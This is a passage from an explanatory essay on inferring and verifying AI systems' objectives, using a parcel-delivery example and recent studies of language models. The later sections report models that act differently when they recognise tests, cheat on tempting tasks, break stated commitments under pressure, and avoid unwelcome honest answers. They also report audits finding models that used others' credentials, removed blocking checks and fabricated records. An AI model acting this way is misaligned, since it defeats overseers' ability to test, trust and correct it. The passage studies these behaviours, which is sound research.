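H's function, which gives 10 for c and 0 for the rest, meets both conditions. So does a function that gives 0 for everything, but it would fit any other behaviour too, because every policy would earn the same. A function that gives −1 for w and b and 0 for a and c also meets them, but a machine with that objective is only trying to get away from the depot. If the junction had a parking space, the machine would earn as much by staying there with the parcel aboard as by delivering it.

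Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying all the rewards by ten changes no choice. We can remove some of the rest by observing more, for instance by adding the parking space and seeing what A does. If an agent always acts optimally, watching it in a rich enough range of environments resolves the ambiguity that matters, but people don't always act optimally.

### Telling goals from errors

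Suppose H delivers ten parcels a day. Nine go out in the morning, when only the river bridge is fast enough to get them there on time. The tenth goes out after five, when the bridge is closed and only the main road is fast enough. H heads for the bridge every time, so nine parcels arrive on time and one is late. Most people would guess that H wants all ten to arrive on time but forgets that the bridge closes.

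Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that H's behaviour cannot establish this. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits H if p(R) is H's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy completely, so watching H for longer would add nothing. At least five pairs fit:

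| Reading of H | Planner | Reward function | How to maximise this reward for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Finds the best route, but ignores closing times | 1 for each on-time parcel | Take the main road after five |
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever H does, 0 for anything else | Keep driving to the closed bridge |
| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever H does, 0 for anything else | Do anything except what H does |
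| No goal | Gives H's actions, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Any action will do |
| Forgetful, reversed | Does what the forgetful planner would do for the opposite reward | −1 for each on-time parcel | Make every parcel late |

All five make identical predictions about H, even on streets where nobody has seen H drive, but they have different implications for what would help. An assistant can ignore this difference if it only has to imitate H, but not if it is supposed to do better than H.

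Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Without assumptions about the planner, we cannot rule out that reward function from H's behaviour.

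The usual remedy when many hypotheses fit the data is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Take the simplest pair that fits H. A short extra instruction applies its planner to its reward function, which gives H's policy. From the policy, a few more lines produce the rational, anti-rational or goalless pair. None of these three can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair:

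K(rational, anti-rational or goalless pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where K is complexity and c is a small constant. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R). Simplicity cannot tell H's goal from its exact opposite.

The forgetful reading is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only qualitatively and present it as a conjecture. A full account of a person's biases has to state how strong each one is and where it applies. In one experiment they discuss, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in Allais's case. Their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing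 an argument.

The theorem also has a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of H is a single character, but only if they already knew that account.

Requiring an objective to compress the agent's choices, as the definition of a functional objective does, doesn't help. The shortest program that reproduces H's driving may well search for on-time routes on a map without closing times, but the goalless pair's planner can contain that whole program. So we may find the right program through compression and still not know which part of it is the goal.

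### What assumptions can add

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring an agent's objective. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a small number of them would let a machine infer the rest from enough data.

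Three assumptions would narrow down what H might want. Most people would accept them, but none of them comes from watching H drive. The first is that H gets what H wants more often than H would by picking roads at random, which excludes the anti-rational, goalless and reversed readings. The second is that H cares about when parcels arrive and not about the manoeuvres themselves, which excludes a reward for "whatever H does". These two still allow a rational H who wants nine parcels on time and the tenth late. The third assumption, that H's wishes for parcels don't depend on the time of day, excludes that reading.

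A common assumption in practice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent picks each option with probability proportional to

exp(β · value of the option),

where β measures how reliably it picks the better one. If H takes the main road 88% of the time and the shortcut 12%, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 2, so β times the difference in value is 2. Frequencies thus reveal how much better one option is, which a single best choice does not.

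Only some wrong assumptions do harm. In a one-off choice, a wrong β is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred values. If the real β is 3 and the observer assumes 1, every inferred difference in value is three times too large. But noisy rationality treats errors as random, and H makes the same error every evening. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will therefore conclude that H wants the tenth parcel to be late.

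Assuming the wrong discount factor also does harm. Suppose H is indifferent between delivering parcel X, which has value x and is an hour away, and parcel Y, which has value y and is three hours away. If H's discount factor is 0.5 per hour, then 0.5x = 0.125y, so Y is worth four times as much as X. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 gets 0.9x = 0.729y and concludes that Y is worth only 1.23 times as much. If A uses this estimate to choose between delivering two parcels like X or one like Y, all equally near, it will deliver the two like X. H then gets half the value it could have had, even though the observer recorded its choices perfectly.

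Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study such errors more generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). For measuring alignment, the examples above show that the inferred objective is only as reliable as the assumption about the planner.

### Does the system have a goal at all?

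Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function even for a system that pursues no goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) first ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we assume it is pursuing a given objective. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

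Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For an objective U, they first work out how an agent would behave if it pursued U with some degree of skill and was otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, this gives the noisy rationality formula, with β standing for skill. They then find the β that best predicts what the system really does, and compare that prediction with random guessing:

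MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)].

Here d is the action the system takes, π_β(d) is its probability under the model, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the system's behaviour. When there are several decisions, the total is the sum of the terms for each.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the difference between the two scores, 0.19.

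| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG for wanting cheese |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The table is symmetric because β can be negative. A mouse that always avoids cheese scores as goal-directed with respect to cheese as one that always finds it, so MEG cannot distinguish an objective from its reverse. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, which would have the same effect as the first assumption about H above.

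Unlike earlier measures, MEG stays the same when we rescale U, and it is 0 when the system cannot affect U. If we don't know U, we can search a class of objectives for the one with the highest MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. Both scores fell as they made a policy more random. They then kept the policy optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true objective fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, but the score for the best objective in the class stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower objective that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true one did.

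A similar problem is telling an agent's means from its ends. Suppose A affects the customer's satisfaction only through when the parcel arrives. MacDermott and colleagues prove that A must then appear at least as goal-directed towards the arrival time as towards satisfaction. An agent that delivers on time in order to satisfy the customer can therefore look the same as one whose only objective is to deliver on time.

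The score also depends on which variables we consider. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the objective of doing exactly what it does, which is the bottle cap problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. If we leave out the variable the system pursues, the score can be misleadingly low. The score also describes only the situations in which we tested the system. On the depot's training streets, "scan the tag in time" and "deliver in time" would get the same score.

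### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer questions about what they would choose, which gives researchers far more data than a delivery round does. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) collected such answers from 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

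To turn these answers into utilities, they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the answers.

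Utility functions fit the choices of more capable language models better. One test measured how often a model's choices formed a cycle, in which it chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in under 1%. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

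Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. They fitted curves of the form a · ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in different countries. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the curves implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

Such a ratio is easy to overinterpret, because a slight preference for one country can produce a very large ratio when the model's answers barely depend on the number of lives. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e to the power of (the difference in b) / a. A ratio of ten therefore requires a gap of 2.3 in b when the slope is 1, but only 0.69 when the slope is 0.3.

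### Order, wording and the option not to choose

Some answers depend on which option comes first. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, always chose the first option. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so less, and GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders so that a tendency to answer "A" doesn't look like a preference. But the average cannot distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that is indifferent and answers at random, because both score 50%.

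This objection is weaker for strong models whose answers don't change with the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models' economic choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. But models may give consistent answers only when the question forces them to choose.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values mattered more. The models used these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced choice would have produced a ranking from every model, including those that almost never ranked the values when they could decline to. A ranking that a model gives only when forced is weak evidence of the objective it pursues when nobody is asking.

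### What models say and what they choose

Mahajan and colleagues mainly asked whether the values a model states match its choices. They used 16 values drawn from principles published by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. To get the stated ranking, they asked the model which of two values it put first. To get a ranking from its choices, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action served different values, and counted which values its choices favored. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

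The correlation between the values Llama-3.1-405B stated and those it favored in dilemmas was about 0.2 when every answer had to be a firm choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the questions about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were allowed in both, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, because too few firm choices remained to rank the values properly. The same model can therefore seem hypocritical or fairly consistent depending on the answers allowed.

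Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of its stated values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including those of Anthropic's Claude models.

Whereas *Mind the Gap* compares rankings of broad values, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares numbers within a single kind of decision. Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) on four medical tasks concerning heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model reported the probability of illness. In response to a separate prompt, it diagnosed illness, diagnosed no illness or deferred the decision. The researchers then estimated the loss function that best explained the model's decisions,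 assuming it was noisily rational.

The probabilities are essential to this estimate. Leaving aside deferral, a model that minimises expected cost diagnoses illness when

p · (cost of a missed illness) > (1 − p) · (cost of a false alarm),

where p is its probability of illness. If it starts to diagnose illness at p = 0.2, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose that it states a ratio of ten to one when asked. Its threshold should then be 1/11, or about 0.09, so it is missing patients whom its stated costs would have it diagnose. If we didn't know p, we couldn't tell whether it undervalued missed illnesses or underestimated how likely they were.

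Yamin and colleagues found that all the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their own decisions, and that the models also had trouble adopting costs a user specified. The probability a model reports may not be the belief that drives its decision. Yamin and colleagues tried other ways of asking for the probability and added noise to the answers, but their results did not change significantly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates beliefs from a model's internal activity as well as from its reports.

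Other 2026 studies compare models' self-descriptions with outside ratings of their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about themselves and collected ratings of their open-ended answers from people and language models. On a trait close to helpfulness, self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at 0.53 when language models did the rating, but only 0.18 when people did. A study that relied on language models as raters would have found the self-descriptions fairly accurate.

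An agent's statement can also be true most of the time and still not help us predict when it will be false. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), models from the Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM families rated their commitment to following a policy, and the rating in every run counted as strong or absolute commitment. Under pressure, the models then broke the policy in 2.9% (Gemma), 5.5% (DeepSeek) and 6.2% (GLM) of runs. The stated commitments were accurate about 95% of the time, but they were the same whether the model went on to keep the policy or break it.

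*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The models' choices were nearly identical to one another, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, but matched their declared values only to a limited extent. Humans showed a similar gap, so a mismatch between declared values and choices is not evidence of deceit.

### Choices with consequences

When a model makes a choice in a dilemma, it is still producing text about an imaginary situation. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) contrasts the principles a model states in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios, and calls the decisions revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that telling a model it controls a runaway trolley does not make it face a real choice. The same objection applies to the 3,000 dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* and to medical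 decisions that affect no patient.

Wang and colleagues instead made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a short and a long version of a task. Models picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like writing metaphors. This difference was generally larger for more capable models.

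In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The penalty for such a question was 310 points on the scale Wang and colleagues used, which means a model would pick it about one time in seven over an otherwise similar question at the scale's baseline. A developer who looked only at the answers would miss this tendency, because it shows up in which questions the models leave unanswered.

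These choices affect what the model does next, which makes them better evidence than answers about parrots and paintings. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to state their values, however, so the results cannot show whether the models' choices match their stated values. It is also unclear what objective the choices reflect, since a model that picks the shorter list might be trying to avoid tedium or might have picked up a habit of choosing short lists in training.

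### From a pattern of choices to an objective

If a fitted utility function describes an objective, it should predict what the model does outside the questions used to fit it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, so by that standard the preferences were highly coherent.

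Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of language models judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the outcomes. They ran the same comparison for other changes to the prompt.

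| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first text won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, compared with one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect was small. The models were able to write better, since a plea for effort improved their writing. Described outcomes could also affect their work, since harmful ones made it worse. But promising outcomes the models had ranked highly didn't lead them to write better. They may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. That would explain the lack of improvement, but they might then have treated the original choices as fiction too.

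Fitted objectives predict better when the new situation resembles the old one. Yamin and colleagues used their estimated costs to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if someone changed its costs, and found the predictions useful even though the models were not fully consistent. These predictions were all about medical diagnosis. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) runs a wider test, comparing preferences inferred from strategic games with those inferred from a battery of standard economic choices. It also estimates errors alongside preferences. To do this, it has to assume a form for the planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it uses noisy rationality plus occasional lapses in which the model picks at random.

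The data therefore support claims such as "in diagnosis tasks like these, this model decides as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm". This describes part of a functional objective, for a limited range of situations and an assumed planner. The claim would deserve more confidence if it held with the answer options in either order, under several wordings, and with a neutral answer available, and if it also predicted actions with consequences. The model's own statement of its goal is much weaker evidence, unless someone has shown that its statements vary with its behaviour.

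Comparing two agents adds another difficulty, because the assumed planner may suit one and not the other. Suppose the depot infers objectives for H and A on the assumption that neither ever forgets anything. H, who forgets the bridge closure, will seem to want the tenth parcel delivered late. If A has H's real objective and a working clock, it will take the main road after five, and the functions inferred for A and H will differ even though their objectives are the same. A machine that aims to deliver the tenth parcel late will drive exactly as H does, so the distance between the functions inferred for it and for H will be 0.

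## Can a test show that a machine's objective agrees with a human's?

H can find out whether A is aligned without working out A's whole objective. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short "driver's test", a fixed set of questions that H could put to any machine. They call a policy ε-value aligned in an environment if its regret under H's reward function is at most ε from every state. If ε is 0, the policy is exactly aligned.

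A short test has to support conclusions about situations it doesn't cover. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that A is rational, meaning that every action it might take is optimal for some reward function. A rational A is exactly aligned with H in an environment if every policy that is optimal for A's reward function is also optimal for H's. This condition allows A to prefer bay 3 where that doesn't reduce H's reward, but it excludes a machine that is indifferent to everything, because every policy is optimal for such a machine.

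### A grid with two kinds of cell

Brown and colleagues illustrate their test with a small grid of white and grey cells. In this depot version, the white cells are roads and the grey cell is a street full of pedestrians.

| Depot (white) | Pedestrian street (grey) | Customer (white) |
|---|---|---|
| Road (white) | Road (white) | Road (white) |

A moves up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if the move would take it off the grid. The task ends when A reaches the customer. Each white cell on A's route earns w, each grey cell earns g, and there is no discount. For H, w is −1 and g is −10. The detour along the bottom row covers five white cells and is worth −5, while the direct route is worth −12, so H wants A to take the detour.

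The consistent reward set is the set that Ng and Russell described, which contains every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. For H's policy, comparing the best move with the three others in each of the five cells where A has a choice gives 15 inequalities, but two of them imply the rest:

- w ≤ 0, so A gains nothing by spending longer on the road.
- g ≤ 3w, so the detour, which replaces the grey cell with three white ones, is at least as good as the direct route.

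This set is too large to serve as a test of alignment. It includes w = 0 and g = −1, for which A could circle the white cells forever without losing reward. It also includes w = −1 and g = −3, for which the two routes earn equal reward and A might take either. Brown and colleagues exclude such cases by making the inequalities strict. The remaining region, w < 0 and g < 3w, is the aligned reward polytope (a polytope is a region with flat sides). Any rational machine whose weights lie inside it is exactly aligned with H in this grid.

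| A's w and g | In the consistent reward set | In the aligned reward polytope | What A might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −10 | yes | yes | take the detour |
| −2, −7 | yes | yes | take the detour |
| −1, −3 | yes | no | take either route |
| 0, −1 | yes | no | never arrive |
| −1, −2 | no | no | drive through the pedestrians |

Two questions are enough to tell whether A's weights lie inside the polytope. The first is whether A, in the cell below the customer, prefers delivering at once to waiting a step. If it does, then w < 0. The second is whether A prefers the detour from the depot to the direct route. If it does, then 5w > 2w + g, so g < 3w.

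Passing the test shows agreement only on this grid. Suppose roadworks lengthen the detour, so that it crosses five white cells instead of the grey one. H still prefers the detour, because five white cells score −5 and the grey cell scores −10. For the machine with weights −2 and −7, the white cells score −10 and the grey cell scores −7, so it drives through the pedestrians.

### What H can ask

The number of questions depends on what A can answer. Suppose the reward function is a weighted sum of k features, such as the two colours in the grid.

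| What A can report | Questions H needs |
|---|---|
| All its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most k |
| The value it expects from a state or action | at most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states one action can lead to |
| Which of two routes it prefers | few, because random questions shrink the region of possible weights exponentially |
| The action it takes in a chosen state | no finite number is enough |

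The last row holds because A may act at random. A machine that takes the right turn 99% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 such questions correctly. In a finite grid, H could get a definite answer by learning the probability of every action in every state, but observing A's actions only gives H estimates of those probabilities.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can cover every environment that shares the same states and the same reward function for H. Both apply Ramsey's procedure to every state at once, by letting A either stay in its current state forever or gamble between the states that H values most and least. Suppose H's rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state is worth 0.6. The gamble's chance of reaching the best state is slightly below 0.6 in one environment, where A should stay, and slightly above 0.6 in the other, where A should gamble. If A does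 both, its value for that state must be close to 0.6.

The count of two understates how much information the test requires, because each answer is a whole policy with a choice for every state. The proof also doesn't cover a machine that is indifferent between all states, which could give the right answers by chance.

### How well the tests worked

One experiment used an island grid where the goal was worth 50, ordinary cells −1 and water −50. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational machine there. In random grids, Brown and colleagues generated misaligned machines from 50 random reward functions. Tests based on the machine's reward weights or preferences produced no errors. Tests based only on its actions sometimes passed a misaligned machine. The most accurate of these checked the machine's action at each step along a few informative routes. It was nearly perfect but needed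 more questions than a less accurate alternative.

All of these tests start from a written reward function for H. Brown and colleagues tried to do without one in a driving simulation. They asked H to compare pairs of trajectories and estimated H's rewards from the answers. They then dropped the comparisons that H seemed to care little about or that the others made redundant, and tested A on the rest.

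With simulated humans, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons. But the researchers counted a machine as aligned if it agreed with the simulated human on a much larger set of comparisons, from more than 1,000 questions. The result therefore shows that answers to a short questionnaire can predict answers to a long one.

In a pilot study using the researchers' own real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%. They had aimed for equal numbers of aligned and misaligned reward functions, so guessing would have scored about 50%. They labeled each reward function by judging whether one optimal trajectory for it seemed reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified, since a reward function can produce one sensible trajectory and still be wrong elsewhere.

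The guarantees depend on A being rational. A machine with the right objective and a faulty planner could pass every preference question and still drive to a closed bridge. The guarantees also require A's reward function to be a weighted sum of features that H shares. If the test's only features are the colours of the cells, no question can reveal that A values scanned tags. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complex as necessary. They add that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain a human's input and ask for more.

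Finally, A's answers have to reflect the rewards that drive its actions, a condition that Brown and colleagues treat as part of rationality. Zhou and Ackerman's experiments give a reason to doubt that language models meet it. The models' answers about outcomes were highly coherent but had little effect on how well the models worked.

### Does anything matter besides outputs?

Suppose A's route planner sometimes produces a plan to sell a parcel, and a second program inside A deletes every such plan before A acts. If alignment depends only on which outputs follow which inputs, A is aligned, because it never sells a parcel.

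There is a good case for this view. H wants A to leave people no worse off, and A affects them through what it does. A may even need to produce bad plans and reject them in order to choose well. As long as nobody can reliably read a machine's internal computation, H has little besides outputs to judge by.

The opposing view is that the computation matters too. One argument for this view is that the computation helps predict outputs H hasn't seen. For example, the second program may delete only plans that contain the word "sell", and so miss a plan to "auction" the parcel. A's internal workings are therefore evidence about how it would handle inputs nobody has tried, which are usually the ones H is worried about. This doesn't refute the view that only outputs matter, since a machine that auctions parcels has different outputs from one that never does.

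The other argument applies even if A's output is acceptable for every possible input. If A's computation involved suffering, or simulated people who suffered, H might consider that terrible in itself. Unlike a definition based on outputs, one based on H's utility function can take this suffering into account, because an outcome can include what happens inside the machine. Under that definition, H could not verify alignment by checking outputs alone.

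### What 3,000 passes show

If A fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 passes without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A fleet with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million deliveries. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about three million passes without a failure.

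The tests also have to be independent. If H writes 300 situations in ten wordings each, and A treats all ten wordings alike, then n is really 300 and the bound is about 1%.

More importantly, the bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If A passes 3,000 tests on streets where the tags hang on doors, the calculation gives no bound for streets where the tags hang at the kerb. Testers who think of kerbside tags can add them to the tests. A machine that can tell a test from a real delivery is harder to correct for, because every test then differs from real use in a way that affects the machine's behaviour.

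### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models by asking them whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The collection had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model's result is the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript from real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

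These scores depend partly on who wrote the transcripts. All the models in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The public conversations that Li and colleagues collected may also differ from a company's real traffic. And a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

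A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently, and the distortion can go in either direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

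By contrast, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen in which all six models did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar situations from real programming work. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

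The success rate seemed to depend heavily on what the model inferred the test was measuring. It was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% where it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. Still, a developer cannot assume that test scores overstate how well a model does in real cases and correct them by subtracting a margin.

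### What developers conclude from their tests

AI companies publish their test results in system cards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behaviour audit. In September, it described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit.

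Such rankings compare how models behave in the audit's scenarios, where several objectives could produce the same behaviour. Evaluation awareness makes even this comparison harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for how often a model's internal activity showed that it treated an audit as a test and let this affect a concrete choice.

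| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, an improved audit score could mean that a model behaves better in general or that it recognises more of the scenarios.

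Anthropic also judges overall risk. It described the alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.8 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8* by the blogger thezvi. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 remains "low", but describes Anthropic's marginal risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". No formula converts the audit scores into a verdict like "low", so the verdict's reliability depends on the judgement of the people who make it.

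OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. One confirmed failure shows that a model does not always behave as its developer intends. An audit that finds no failures is weaker evidence that the model does, because it may have missed the inputs that cause them.

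### Could a program check every machine?

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a program that reads any machine's code and correctly decides whether the machine is aligned, so H cannot use one in place of testing A's outputs. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

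*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof. Applied to alignment, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Let q be an aligned program, and suppose that a program that never produces any output does not count as aligned.
2. Take any program M and any input x. Write a new program that first runs M on x and then, if M ever finishes, does whatever q does.
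3. If M finishes, the new program behaves like q and is aligned. If M runs forever, the new program never produces an output and is not aligned.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether M finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M and x, so the checker cannot exist.

If we count a silent program as aligned, the same proof works with a misaligned program in place of q.

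The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it does not rule out a proof that a particular machine is aligned. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that designers should build machines from parts with proven properties, so that the whole machine can be checked from the start.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. If its input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is hardly practical, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible values.

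Their more practical proposal is a filter, in which a "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output that it accepts. The judge therefore accepts every output of the combined system, whatever the network computes, but the system may be less useful if the default appears often. The machine that deletes its plans to sell parcels has the same design, which can make its outputs acceptable even if its planner's objective is nothing like H's.

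An agent that runs a network repeatedly may never stop, so the judge may never receive a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to make every such system reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes alignment possible to check without making the system aligned.

The filter also needs a judge that applies H's standard, and they describe defining one as the main practical difficulty. A judge that examines one turn at a time might approve every turn on a route to the wrong address. A judge that examines only whether tags were scanned would repeat the mistake in the depot's original reward function.

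## Can a human's internal states be compared with a machine's?

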